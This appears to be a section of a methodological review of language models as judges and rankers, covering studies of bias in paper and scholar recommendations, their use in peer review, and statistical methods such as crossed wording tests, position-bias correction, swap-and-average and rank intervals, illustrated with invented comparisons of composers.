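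Some pairs of papers are more informative to compare than others. It is hard to say whether a paper on protein folding is better than one on voting systems, and the answer may depend on how the judge weighs the two fields. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) trains a model to compare papers and prioritizes pairs from overlapping research areas. A ranking still needs some comparisons between areas, because without them Bradley–Terry cannot place papers from different areas on one scale.

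### Recommending papers to cite

Studies of bias in recommendations seem to disagree. Jiangen He (2026), in *Who Gets Cited?*, found a preference for papers by men, while Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, rejected all four of their hypotheses about bias. The researchers asked for different things and measured bias differently.

In the first experiment, four models received the title and abstract of a new article and a pool of 20, 30 or 48 papers that it cited. They had to pick the most relevant papers, usually ten. The pools came from 660 articles in 22 fields. All the authors' names were invented and clearly male or female. Each paper appeared under both kinds of name in the same place on the list, so relevance and position can't explain a difference in how often the models picked papers under male and female names.

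When the pool was unbalanced, GPT-4o picked papers by men more often than their share of the pool would predict, while the Claude models mostly favoured whichever gender was in the majority. No model showed a significant preference when half the papers were by women, so a test that used only balanced lists would have missed these biases. Instructions meant to reduce the bias had only a modest effect.

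Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4 to recommend 50 papers and 50 scholars in each of four areas of artificial intelligence, without giving them a list to choose from. They then compared the answers with their own lists of important papers and scholars, compiled from citation counts and expert knowledge. The recommended scholars didn't differ significantly in gender, race or country from those on the researchers' lists.

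That benchmark is mostly men, so a model that matches it also names mostly men. The models added no detectable bias to the existing imbalance, but this result can't show how they would treat the same paper under a woman's name. The samples were also small, and only 20% of Claude's recommendations, 15% of GPT-4o's and 3% of GLM-4's counted as correct.

The finding on citations depends even more on the benchmark. The recommended papers had fewer citations on average than the benchmark papers, so Tian and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that models favour highly cited work. But they had chosen the benchmark papers partly for their high citation counts, and they counted any recommendation with fewer than 100 citations as false. They also concluded that the models preferred highly cited papers to less cited ones, and both conclusions can be true because a model can favour well-known papers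 and still miss the most famous ones.

In an experiment by Algaba and colleagues that He describes, models suggested references for recent articles. They favoured highly cited papers more than the articles' human authors had.

The choice of benchmark is enough to explain the conflict over citations. The conflict over gender could be explained by the difference in design or by the prompt, since choosing from a list and recalling papers from memory are different tasks. Separating these two explanations would require an experiment that changed the invented names within one kind of prompt at a time.

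### Naming leading scholars

Three related studies share the title *Whose Name Comes Up?*. In the earliest, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models for lists of physicists three times a day for a month. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of names on both lists by the number of different names across the two. Two top-five lists that share four names contain six different names, so they score 4/6, or 0.67.

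The lists changed between runs even at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 70B's lists varied most, but it was the most consistently accurate at naming real physicists. Mixtral 8x7B's lists varied least, but it often put the same name on a list twice and was generally less accurate. Scholars based in the United States made up 30% of the authors in the researchers' database but more than half of the recommendations.

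All six models favoured senior and highly cited physicists. That may be right for a question about the most influential physicists, but it was a fault when the prompt specified early-career researchers. Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, suggest why models name well-known scholars more easily. They prompted three models to list the co-authors of 1,596 researchers, and the models recalled about twice as large a share of co-authors for highly cited researchers as for less cited ones. Reference lists repeat the names of highly cited authors many times, which gives a model more chances to learn them.

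Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, varied the prompt most thoroughly. They gave 43 models 2,160 versions of a request for scholars, ten times each. The versions differed in language, in the user's role (a student looking for a supervisor or a director looking to hire), in the user's country, and in the field, seniority and number of scholars requested. The table shows how much of the variation in four measures some of these choices explained:

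| What varied | Same names on a repeat | Scholar in the right field | Scholar in the user's country | Ethnic diversity of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| User's role | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| User's country | 1% | 2% | 22% | 24% |
| Number of scholars requested | 2% | 24% | 10% | 1% |
| Model | 25% | 6% | 3% | 2% |

Asking for ten scholars instead of one lowered the share of scholars in the right field by about 42 percentage points. The model therefore follows the criteria less well when asked for a longer list.

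Despite the zeros for language, a question in Spanish could still produce different names from one in English. The researchers measured the accuracy and make-up of each list, and two lists with no name in common can be equally accurate and diverse. The study of disputed inventions compared the names themselves, and they did vary with the language. The user's country is hard to call irrelevant, since a student in Japan may well want a supervisor there.

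Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, tested settings that a user can change. Raising the temperature made 22 models name different physicists from one run to the next, but the lists became no more diverse. Asking for a balanced list increased diversity, but the models refused more often and named fewer people who could be found in the records. For two Gemini models, web search had little effect on accuracy and tended to make the lists less diverse and less repeatable.

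### Where reviewers and institutions use these judgments

The best-known trial took place at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. According to Howell and colleagues, the organizers used a model to give feedback on randomly selected reviews, and 27% of reviewers updated a review in response. The reviewers had already read the papers and could ignore the model's advice. The 27% figure does not measure whether their verdicts became more accurate.

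Much of the use of language models in peer review is informal. Howell and colleagues cite an estimate that language models may have substantially modified up to 17% of the sentences in reviews at leading computer science conferences. They also cite evidence that AI-assisted reviews raise borderline papers' scores and chances of acceptance.

Universities and funders have tried using models earlier in the process. *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (2025) tested ChatGPT for universities' internal reviews before a national assessment. The researchers adjusted the prompts after looking at the scores, partly to make them more stable, so the scores may be less stable on new papers. In Spain, the "la Caixa" Foundation has piloted AI screening of biomedical research proposals.

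A model that screens proposals in effect rejects the ones it ranks low, unless a person still reads them. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes a safer use, in which a model's ranking determines which papers get an extra human review. A mistake in that ranking wastes a reviewer's time or leaves a borderline paper with fewer reviews, but it doesn't reject the paper.

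Even when a model only gives advice, it can determine the outcome if people seldom question that advice. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which people followed a model's biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. A conference could measure its model's influence by asking reviewers to record a score before they see the model's advice, then counting how many change their scores.

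## Estimating how unstable a ranking is

Most of the experiments so far changed one feature of the question at a time. A tester has to combine the changes to find out how far to trust a particular ranking, because a judge that ignores the order of the names under one wording may be influenced by it under another.

### A crossed test

For a ranking of composers, the test could run as follows:

1. Fix the criterion. "Greater" and "more influential" need separate tests.
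2. Write several wordings that ask for the same decision, and settle the list before collecting any answers.
3. Write each wording in both directions, one asking for the greater composer and one for the lesser.
4. Ask every version with the names in both orders.
5. Repeat every version several times, always in a new conversation.
6. Record which composer each answer ranks higher, and count ties, refusals and unreadable replies separately.

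With ten wordings and four repeats, one pair of composers takes 10 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 160 questions. Ten composers make 45 pairs, so comparing every pair takes 7,200 questions.

In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on six judges and collected over a million judgments, but they did not change the direction. They counted unusable replies as a separate outcome. On one set of questions, 82% of Claude Haiku 4.5's replies were unusable, so leaving them out would have meant assessing the judge on the other 18%.

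They measure instability as the chance that two answers disagree when each comes from a randomly chosen wording and order. This chance splits into four parts:

total disagreement = wording + order + interaction + repeat noise

The interaction is the extent to which the effect of order changes with the wording. Suppose a judge picks Bach over Mozart this often:

| | Bach named first | Mozart named first |
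|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 90% | 70% |
| Wording 2 | 70% | 50% |

Bach wins 70% of the time overall, so two random answers disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The same calculation within each of the four cells gives 0.18, 0.42, 0.42 and 0.50. Their average, 0.38, is the repeat noise. Bach's share is 80% under the first wording and 60% under the second, each 0.1 from the overall figure, so the wording contributes 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. The order also contributes 0.02. The interaction is zero because naming Mozart first lowers Bach's share by 20 points under both wordings.

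Changing the wording moves Bach's win share by 20 percentage points, but the wording accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.42. The formula squares the differences, which makes them look small, so a tester should also report the change in win share.

Having few repeats makes the wording effect look too large. A judge with no preference might pick Bach three times out of four under one wording and once out of four under another, purely by chance. With K wordings, two orders and R repeats of each version, the average excess is:

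excess = (K − 1) / (2KR) × repeat noise

Feng and colleagues checked their correction by giving a Qwen model the same prompt under several different labels. With two repeats, the uncorrected estimate of the wording effect was 0.041, even though the wording was identical. The corrected estimate was −0.005.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut Qwen3.6 27B's repeat noise from 0.354 to 0.006 but raised its corrected wording effect from 0.011 to 0.054. The uncorrected effect was 0.055 at both temperatures, which hid the change. A judge that leans slightly towards Bach under one wording and slightly towards Mozart under another gives mixed answers to both at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it picks Bach every time under the first and Mozart every time under the second. Testers should therefore run the judge at the temperature people will use.

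### Prompt, model and repeats

A test with several models can also measure how much of the variation comes from the choice of model. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. They scored how original the ideas were and counted them:

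| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Differences in how models respond to each prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeats | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The 36.4% is not an estimate of the effect of paraphrasing, because five of the ten prompts used a distinct strategy, such as telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet. The four minor variations, which included a paraphrase and a version with typing errors, scored about as well as the plain prompt. The models were also producing ideas rather than judging them, so none of these percentages should carry over to a ranking of composers.

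The study also shows that some candidates' ranks can be much more stable than others'. Gemini 3 Pro came first or second for originality under every prompt. Grok 4.1 came first when told that it was the most creative person, but fell as low as 11th under other prompts.

A model judge may score the same response differently each time it rates it, and this noise can be a large part of the variance in its ratings. When Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models rate the same responses 50 times, differences between ratings of the same response made up 44.7% of the variance in scores. If two responses are rated once each and get an 8 and a 9, the scores are therefore only weak evidence that the second is better.

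### More repeats or more wordings?

Suppose a judge picks Bach over Mozart 72% of the time on average. Its win share for Bach varies between wordings with a variance of 0.04, which is a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Individual answers to the same wording vary with a variance of 0.16. If the tester picks wordings at random, the standard error of the measured win share is:

standard error = √(0.04 / number of wordings + 0.16 / total number of answers)

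Forty answers to one wording give a standard error of √(0.04 + 0.004), or about 0.21. Asking ten wordings four times each also takes 40 questions, but lowers the standard error to √(0.004 + 0.004), or about 0.09. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate. With ten wordings, it runs from about 54% to 90%, so Bach is the likely winner. With one wording, it extends down to about 31%, so the usual winner could be Mozart.

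A tester who used only one wording would miss this problem, because the 40 answers would vary only through repeat noise. The tester would calculate a standard error of √0.004, or 0.06. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which a judge gave identical scores in two runs. Its reliability was therefore a perfect 1.000, and identical scores would have produced that figure however poor the judge was.

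Asking 40 wordings once each would lower the standard error further, to 0.07. But the tester could not then separate the variation caused by wording from repeat noise, so each wording needs at least two answers.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the same trade-off with simulated ratings of 120 texts. Repeated ratings from a single model and prompt agreed closely, at about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the resulting ranking had a reliability of only 0.74 when allowing for other acceptable prompts and models. Five repeats raised this to 0.78, four ratings from four prompts to 0.84, and four ratings from two prompts and two models to 0.88. Kishore chose the size of each effect when generating the data, so the figures illustrate the method but don't describe real judges.

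Judging more candidates doesn't solve the problem either. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the variance from the choice of prompt and judge doesn't shrink as the number of items grows. Ordinary confidence intervals do narrow, so they become more misleading on large datasets.

### Estimating error without a right answer

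The swap test can give an estimate of how often a judge is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answers. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, starts from the assumption that every verdict is wrong with the same probability, ε, and that errors in the two orders are independent. The two verdicts disagree when exactly one is wrong:

P(disagree) = 2ε(1 − ε)

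If swapping the names changes the winner in 32% of pairs, ε is 0.2. The judge is then right in both orders on 64% of pairs and wrong in both on 4%, so about 6% of its stable verdicts are wrong. An ε of 0.8 also solves the equation, so the tester has to assume that the judge does better than chance.

Position bias violates the assumption. A judge that always picks the first name is wrong half the time, but its verdict changes on every pair when the names are swapped. The formula can't produce a flip rate above 50%, so no value of ε fits DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of 53.2% on the Guardian summaries.

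Li therefore also uses two error rates, ε₁ when the better candidate comes first and ε₂ when it comes second:

P(disagree) = ε₁(1 − ε₂) + ε₂(1 − ε₁)

A judge whose verdicts disagree between the two orders 32% of the time could have a 20% error rate in each order. It could also make no errors when the better candidate comes first and err 32% of the time when the better candidate comes second, for an average error rate of 16%. Li tries to estimate the two error rates separately by repeating the comparisons and fitting the results to simulated rankings.

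Li's results suggest that the simple formula fails in practice. When GPT-4.1 mini compared 100 short poems, its verdicts disagreed on 39% of pairs, which implies an ε of 0.27. Li's estimate is 0.13, based on how far the poems' win totals were from those of a perfect ranking. An error rate of 0.13 would produce disagreement on only 23% of pairs. The two fitted rates, 0.155 and 0.100, would produce 22%, so position bias of this simple kind can't explain the gap. A likely reason is that errors are concentrated in close pairs, where they have little effect on the overall ranking.

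The estimates also depend on the prompt. Li tried leaving out the type of text, translating the prompt into Chinese and removing the opening instructions. Each change altered the estimated error by more than a third on average across the six models.

A more basic problem is that a judge can make the same error in both orders. For example, a judge that chose alphabetically would have an error of zero under the formula. For a question such as who was the greater composer, ε can at most describe how often the judge departs from its own underlying preference.

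### Separating preference from position

*BayesJudge* uses the swap test to estimate a judge's preference and its position bias together. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of one result divided by the chance of the other. If θ is the preference for Bach and β is the pull of first place, then:

log-odds of Bach when named first = 2θ + 2β

log-odds of Bach when named second = 2θ − 2β

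Suppose Bach wins 90% of the time when named first and 40% when named second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41, which gives θ = 0.45 and β = 0.65. A tester who used only the first order would know that θ and β add up to 1.10, but not how much each contributes. The 90% win rate could come from a strong preference for Bach with no position bias, or from a strong position bias with no preference.

The researchers applied the method to three judges comparing news summaries at temperature 0, with ties allowed:

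| Judge | Pairs affected by position | Second place won both times | First place won both times | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 | −2.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 | −0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 | −0.11 |

The main experiments used 1,000 pairs. A negative β means that the model favours the summary shown second. Leaving ties aside, the β values imply that Claude Haiku 4.5 would pick the second of two equally good summaries 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 55%.

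The method may underestimate strong biases. When the researchers simulated a judge with a β of 2.0, the estimate settled at 1.40. The model also leaves out other influences, such as the length of a summary.

For each pair, *BayesJudge* gives probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie. Its uncertainty correlated at 0.40 with disagreement among eight human raters, so it partly reflects how hard the pairs were to judge. The researchers also prove that forced choices can't show how often a judge sees a tie. A 60–40 split in favour of Bach could come from a judge that always has a preference, or from one that usually has none and breaks its ties 60–40.

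### Does a quick shuffle find the unstable lists?

A long list has too many possible orders to try them all, so one shortcut is to have the model rank each list in two orders and treat the lists whose rankings change most as unstable. Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, tested whether the rankings of those lists also change most in other orders.

Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with seven billion parameters, ranked lists of 20 films or videos for users of recommendation services. Du measured how much each ranking changed between two orders of the list, then between four new orders. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between the two measurements ranged from −0.06 to 0.28. When the set of four included the original two orders, the correlation rose to 0.60–0.72.

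Much of that higher figure comes from counting the same rankings twice. If a list happens to change a lot between the first two orders, that change also raises its score over any four orders that include them. A tester who checks a quick measure of instability against a longer one therefore needs to run the longer measure on new orders.

Starting with four orders instead of two clearly helped in only one combination, where the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Du's result is about which lists are less stable than others. Testing many lists in two random orders each can still give a reasonable estimate of average instability. Larger models may behave differently.

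### Reporting the ranking

For a single pair, the report should give the win share with its interval, the range across wordings and the number of refusals. In the invented example, that could be "Bach won 72% of answers (95% interval 54% to 90%), Mozart won more often under one of the ten wordings, and the judge refused 3% of the time."

For a full ranking, each candidate needs a range of ranks. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) builds these ranges by counting the rivals that are clearly better or clearly worse:

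best possible rank = 1 + number of clearly better rivals

worst possible rank = number of candidates − number of clearly worse rivals

A rival is clearly better or worse if the interval for the difference between the two scores excludes zero. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of the other pairs "statistically unresolved". Suppose a test of five composers leaves three pairs unresolved: Bach and Mozart, Mozart and Beethoven, and Beethoven and Haydn. The ranges are then:

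| Composer | Clearly better rivals | Clearly worse rivals | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 0 | 3 | 1–2 |
| Mozart | 0 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Beethoven | 1 | 1 | 2–4 |
| Haydn | 2 | 1 | 3–4 |
| Telemann | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The test puts Bach above Beethoven but can't separate Mozart from either, so these composers don't fall into neat tiers. Listing the unresolved pairs is clearer than drawing a line between groups. At the chosen confidence level, the rule in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) places Bach and Mozart in the top three, because their worst possible ranks are 2 and 3. It also rules Telemann out, but the test can't settle whether Beethoven or Haydn belongs in the top three.

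The confidence level has to apply to all the comparisons together. Ten equally matched composers make 45 pairs, and testing each pair at the usual 5% level would wrongly find a difference in about two of them. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* uses Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons.

For pairwise verdicts, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) describes finding the intervals by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the Bradley–Terry scores on many random resamples of the data. In a crossed test, the tester should resample whole wordings, keeping each wording's answers together. Resampling single answers would treat them as independent and make the intervals too narrow.

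Even a careful test may not separate models that rank next to each other. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, had GPT-4o mini repeat its judgments ten times. The resulting intervals were about as wide as the typical gaps between adjacent models, so the researchers recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers. The intervals reflected only the variation across one judge's repeated judgments, and allowing for different wordings could only have widened them.

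### Choosing the wordings

The standard error of 0.09 assumes that the ten wordings are a random sample of all the equivalent ways to ask the question. No list of these exists to sample from, so the tester has to choose the wordings. Kishore calls this choice "a substantive decision, not a technical one". Near-identical wordings can hide instability, while a wording that adds a criterion creates differences that aren't instability. Synonyms changed the annotations about investors much less than restructured clauses did, so a tester could get a low figure by using only synonyms or a high one by using only restructured clauses.

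Kishore recommends using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent before collecting any data. The paraphrases should vary in ways that don't matter to the decision, such as the order of the instructions. Feng and colleagues used 48 wordings from four families, including changes of vocabulary and of sentence structure, and found that lowering the temperature increased the wording effect in all four families. They have not yet had people check that the wordings mean the same thing.

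Publishing every wording makes it harder to pick the ones that give a preferred answer. Messing cites a study of annotations made by models in which someone could reverse 68% of statistically significant effects by deliberately choosing the model and prompt to do so.

If experts disagree about whether two wordings are equivalent, as they might with "better" and "greater", the tester can calculate the ranking with and without the disputed wording. If Bach and Mozart change places, their order depends on what "greater" means, and repeating the test more times won't settle it.

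## Averaging over orders and correcting for position

Asking about each pair in both orders lets a tester measure position bias and then reduce it by averaging each candidate's results from the two orders, a method called swap-and-average. If the pair is Bach and Mozart, Bach's advantage from coming first in one question is offset by Mozart's advantage from coming first in the other.

*MEDit-Bench* (2026) used this method to compare videos edited by people and by AI. The AI edits' win rates changed dramatically with the order, although Gemini 3 Pro gave the same answer in 83% to 87% of comparisons when it repeated them in the same order. After averaging, the AI edits had 62.1% of the wins. Averaging also works with more than two options, but *Hearing the Order* (2025), a study of audio models, notes that it takes more computation.

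### Shuffling a whole list

For lists, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, proposed a method called permutation self-consistency. It has three steps:

1. Shuffle the list and ask the model to rank it.
2. Repeat with new shuffles.
3. Find the ranking that is closest to all the answers.

The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of names that they put in opposite orders, which is also what lowers Kendall's tau. Suppose a judge ranks three composers after three shuffles:

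| Order in the question | Judge's ranking |
|---|---|
| Mozart, Beethoven, Bach | Mozart, Bach, Beethoven |
| Beethoven, Bach, Mozart | Bach, Beethoven, Mozart |
| Bach, Mozart, Beethoven | Bach, Mozart, Beethoven |

Three names have six possible rankings. Adding up each one's distances from the three answers gives:

| Possible ranking | Distances | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bach, Mozart, Beethoven | 1 + 1 + 0 | 2 |
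| Mozart, Bach, Beethoven | 0 + 2 + 1 | 3 |
| Bach, Beethoven, Mozart | 2 + 0 + 1 | 3 |
| Mozart, Beethoven, Bach | 1 + 3 + 2 | 6 |
| Beethoven, Bach, Mozart | 3 + 1 + 2 | 6 |
| Beethoven, Mozart, Bach | 2 + 2 + 3 | 7 |

The closest ranking is Bach, Mozart, Beethoven. Checking every possibility takes too long for a long list, but there are fast approximate methods.

Tang and colleagues combined the rankings from 20 shuffles of each list. When GPT-3.5 sorted ten arithmetic expressions by value, a typical single ranking had a tau of 0.64 with the correct order, and the combined ranking had 0.75. For GPT-4, tau rose from 0.84 to 0.90. The gains were smaller for search results, at about 2% for GPT-3.5 and 5% for GPT-4. Five shuffles gave roughly two-thirds of the benefit of 20.

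The researchers also proved that the combined ranking approaches the true one as the number of shuffles grows. The proof assumes that the model always gets some pairs right and makes random errors on the rest. If a model ranks Mozart too high after every shuffle, he will be too high in the combined ranking as well.

### Merging pairs that conflict

When swapping the order of a pair changed the winner, some early systems recorded a tie. Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RankFusion*, showed that this creates many apparent contradictions. They had models compare every pair among 100 search results, which contain 161,700 trios. GPT-4's verdicts were inconsistent in an average of 4,528 trios per search, but only 79 of these were true cycles. In most of the others, two pairs were tied and the third had a winner, as if Bach tied with Mozart and Mozart with Beethoven, but Beethoven beat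 Bach.

That is a contradiction only if a tie means exact equality. If a tie means that two candidates are too close to separate, small differences can add up to a clear one.

Zeng and colleagues instead used the probabilities that the model gave each answer. If it gives Bach a 90% chance when Bach comes first and Mozart a 60% chance when Mozart comes first, Bach wins the pair. They also added an example to the prompt, showing one comparison in both orders. Together, the changes raised GPT-3.5's score for ranking search results from 64.7 to 72.1 out of 100, and GPT-4's from 72.0 to 74.8.

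Cycles remain a problem even when every pair has a clear winner. Sorting programs save comparisons by assuming that if Bach beats Mozart and Mozart beats Telemann, then Bach beats Telemann. When that assumption fails, the result can depend on the starting order. With bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbours and swaps those in the wrong order, GPT-4 scored 72.0 starting from the search engine's order and 39.6 starting from a deliberately difficult one. With heapsort, another sorting method, its score fell only from 73.5 to 72.7.

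To reduce this dependence, Zeng and colleagues merged the lists from both methods using a Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival below it in each list. The merged lists varied less with the starting order than bubble sort's but more than heapsort's, so merging protected against choosing the less stable method.

Ten composers make only 45 pairs, so a tester can compare them all and avoid sorting shortcuts. The closest-ranking method can then resolve any cycle by overriding the weakest result. Suppose that in nine rankings Bach beats Mozart 6–3, Mozart beats Beethoven 7–2 and Beethoven beats Bach 5–4. The closest ranking is Bach, Mozart, Beethoven, which contradicts only the 5–4 majority.

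A tester should still report the cycle, because it may reflect more than noise. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found that models' preferences were often cyclic and that adding or removing irrelevant options changed them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which includes comparisons of jokes and of city populations, reports that several underlying rankings predict a model's choices better than one does.

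### Why averaging shrinks differences

Suppose Bach wins 18 of 20 comparisons with Mozart when he is named first and 8 of 20 when he is named second, the same percentages as in the *BayesJudge* example. His average win share is (0.90 + 0.40) / 2, or 0.65. In log-odds, the preference for Bach is 0.90 (2θ in that example) and the position effect is 1.30 (2β).

At log-odds of 0.90, a judge with the same preference but no position bias would pick Bach 71% of the time, so the plain average of 65% understates the preference. Forty answers are too few to measure either figure precisely, and a 95% interval for the corrected share runs from about 51% to 85%.

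Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out how much averaging shrinks a preference. Let *x* be the gap in strength between Bach and Mozart, γ the judge's sensitivity to that gap, and β the position effect. With σ as the Bradley–Terry curve, Bach's average chance of winning is:

m(x) = ½ [σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β)]

If the composers are equal, *x* is 0 and the two terms add up to 1, so the average is exactly one-half. Averaging has removed the direction of the bias. To see what happens to a small real difference, let D be the judge's net preference for first place, meaning how much more often it picks the first of two equal candidates than the second. The derivation then takes four steps:

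1. The slope of σ at any point is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning at that point. The curve is steepest at p = ½ and flattens towards 0 and 1.
2. An unbiased judge has p = ½ for equal candidates. A small increase in the gap therefore raises the better candidate's chance at a rate of γ/4.
3. For a biased judge, p is (1 + D)/2 when the candidate comes first and (1 − D)/2 when it comes second. In both cases p(1 − p) is (1 − D²)/4, so the average chance rises at a rate of γ(1 − D²)/4.
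4. Dividing the biased judge's rate by the unbiased judge's gives 1 − D².

A judge that nearly always picks the first name will rarely change its pick because of who the candidates are. In the example, a position effect of 1.30 means that the judge would pick the first of two equal candidates 79% of the time. D is then 0.57, and the formula predicts that about 67% of the preference remains after averaging. The actual average, 0.65, has log-odds of 0.62, which is 69% of the corrected preference of 0.90. The formula is exact only for candidates that are nearly equal.

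The loss is small for a mild bias and severe for a strong one. Applying the formula to the position effects estimated in *BayesJudge* gives:

| Judge | Picks the second of two equals | D | Share of a small preference that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55% | −0.11 | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% | −0.52 | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | −0.98 | 4% |

Averaging shrinks a preference but doesn't reverse it, so the preferred candidate still wins the pair if the model is right and there are enough answers. The shrinkage matters more when a tester combines pairs or judges. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIAL* that averaged results generally don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, because averaging shrinks small and large gaps by different proportions.

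For example, suppose a judge has a position effect of 2, and Bach is 1 point stronger than Mozart, who is 1 point stronger than Telemann. Averaged over both orders, Bach beats Mozart 61% of the time, and Mozart beats Telemann equally often. From those two results, Bradley–Terry predicts that Bach will beat Telemann 71% of the time, but the judge's actual average is 74%.

### Testing the correction

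Liu and colleagues' model estimates the position effect along with everything else:

P(first candidate wins) = σ(γ × gap in strength + position effect + length effect + family effect)

Each judge has its own value for γ and for each effect. The last two effects account for a judge's preference for longer responses and for responses from its own family of models. Neither applies to a question that contains only composers' names.

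The shrinkage formula predicts the ratio between a judge's sensitivity estimated with and without its position effect. To test the formula, the researchers used existing verdicts by 18 judges on responses from 45 language models. They estimated the models' strengths and the judges' position effects from 594 questions, then estimated both sensitivities for each judge from 198 other questions.

For the 15 judges with a usable ratio, the observed value averaged 1.03 times the predicted value, and the two correlated at 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Llama 4 Scout's estimated sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when the statistical model included its position effect. The result is good evidence that a judge's position effect carries over to new questions, although the judges' true sensitivities are unknown.

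For a typical judge, swap-and-average loses less sensitivity than this extreme case suggests. The median judge kept 93% of its corrected sensitivity, while Llama 4 Scout kept 54%.

Including position also reduced the error in predicting the judges' verdicts on unseen questions by 14% to 23% across all four datasets. The error was measured by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most. But accounting for which position a judge favours can improve these predictions even if the ranking itself is no better. Predicting human votes is a more demanding test of the ranking, and the error in those predictions fell by only about 1.5% on MT-Bench.

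Correcting for position changed the top of the MT-Bench ranking. When the ranking model did not account for position, Anthropic's claude-v1 came first and GPT-4 second. Including position swapped only these two, and the order of all six candidates then matched a ranking based on 1,689 human votes. Because the comparison was with a model without position, it doesn't show that swap-and-average would have put claude-v1 first.

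Ignoring position can also make a judge look worse than it is. On another dataset, Mixtral 8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges for sensitivity without correction for position and 15th with it. Without the correction, a tester who dropped the three least sensitive judges would have removed Mixtral because of a correctable position bias.

Balancing the orders is still worthwhile. In one of Liu and colleagues' calculations, a judge has a true sensitivity of 1 and a position effect of 1, and the stronger candidate comes first only 40% of the time. A statistical model that leaves out position estimates the judge's sensitivity at 0.53. With balanced orders, the shrinkage formula gives about 0.79. The orders have to be balanced within each pair, because every candidate can come first half the time overall without any pair appearing in both orders.

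A tester who has asked about each pair in only one order may still be able to estimate the position effect. Cai and colleagues show that this requires a suitable loop of comparisons, and comparing any three candidates in all three pairs is enough. Suppose the questions were "Bach or Mozart?", "Mozart or Beethoven?" and "Beethoven or Bach?" When the tester adds the log-odds that the first name wins in each question, the composers' strengths cancel and the sum is three times the position effect.

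Someone could reanalyse the basketball comparisons this way. However, the calculation assumes that the judge's preferences fit a single scale, so a real cycle in those preferences could look like position bias. Asking about each pair in both orders avoids that confusion.

### When averaging hides a preference

*Utility Engineering* (2025) defends averaging over both orders. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. The researchers argue that models have learned to express indifference this way when they aren't allowed to declare a tie. If so, averaging the two answers correctly gives a 50–50 preference.

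Yin and colleagues object that if the first option always wins, averaging over both orders gives the two options the same score even if the model prefers one. Choosing the order at random doesn't help, because it only randomizes which option benefits. The fragile preferences they found, which order had hidden at temperature 0, are evidence that the model does prefer one option in some of these ties.

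A 50–50 average doesn't show that a judge is indifferent. In the shrinkage formula, the share of a preference that remains after averaging approaches 0 as D approaches 1, so a judge with a real preference and a strong position bias looks almost the same as an indifferent one. Adding a position term doesn't solve the problem in the extreme case. If Bach wins 20 of 20 when named first and 0 of 20 when named second, the log-odds are infinite and the data can't show which composer the judge prefers.

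One version of DeepSeek R1 in Liu and colleagues' data picked the first response in more than 99% of matched comparisons. Its estimated sensitivity was zero even with the correction. To learn more about such a judge, a tester needs to get varied answers by asking repeatedly at a higher temperature, or use the model's probabilities for each answer.

Swap-and-average is therefore a good default for a judge with a mild or moderate position bias. When the bias is strong, an even split is not good evidence that the judge rates the two candidates as equal in quality.

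### Adding human comparisons

Even a perfect correction for position recovers only the judge's own preference, which may differ from people's. Cai and colleagues' method also uses a limited number of human comparisons:

1. It estimates each judge's position effect and its scores for the candidates.
2. It combines the judges' scores into a consensus.
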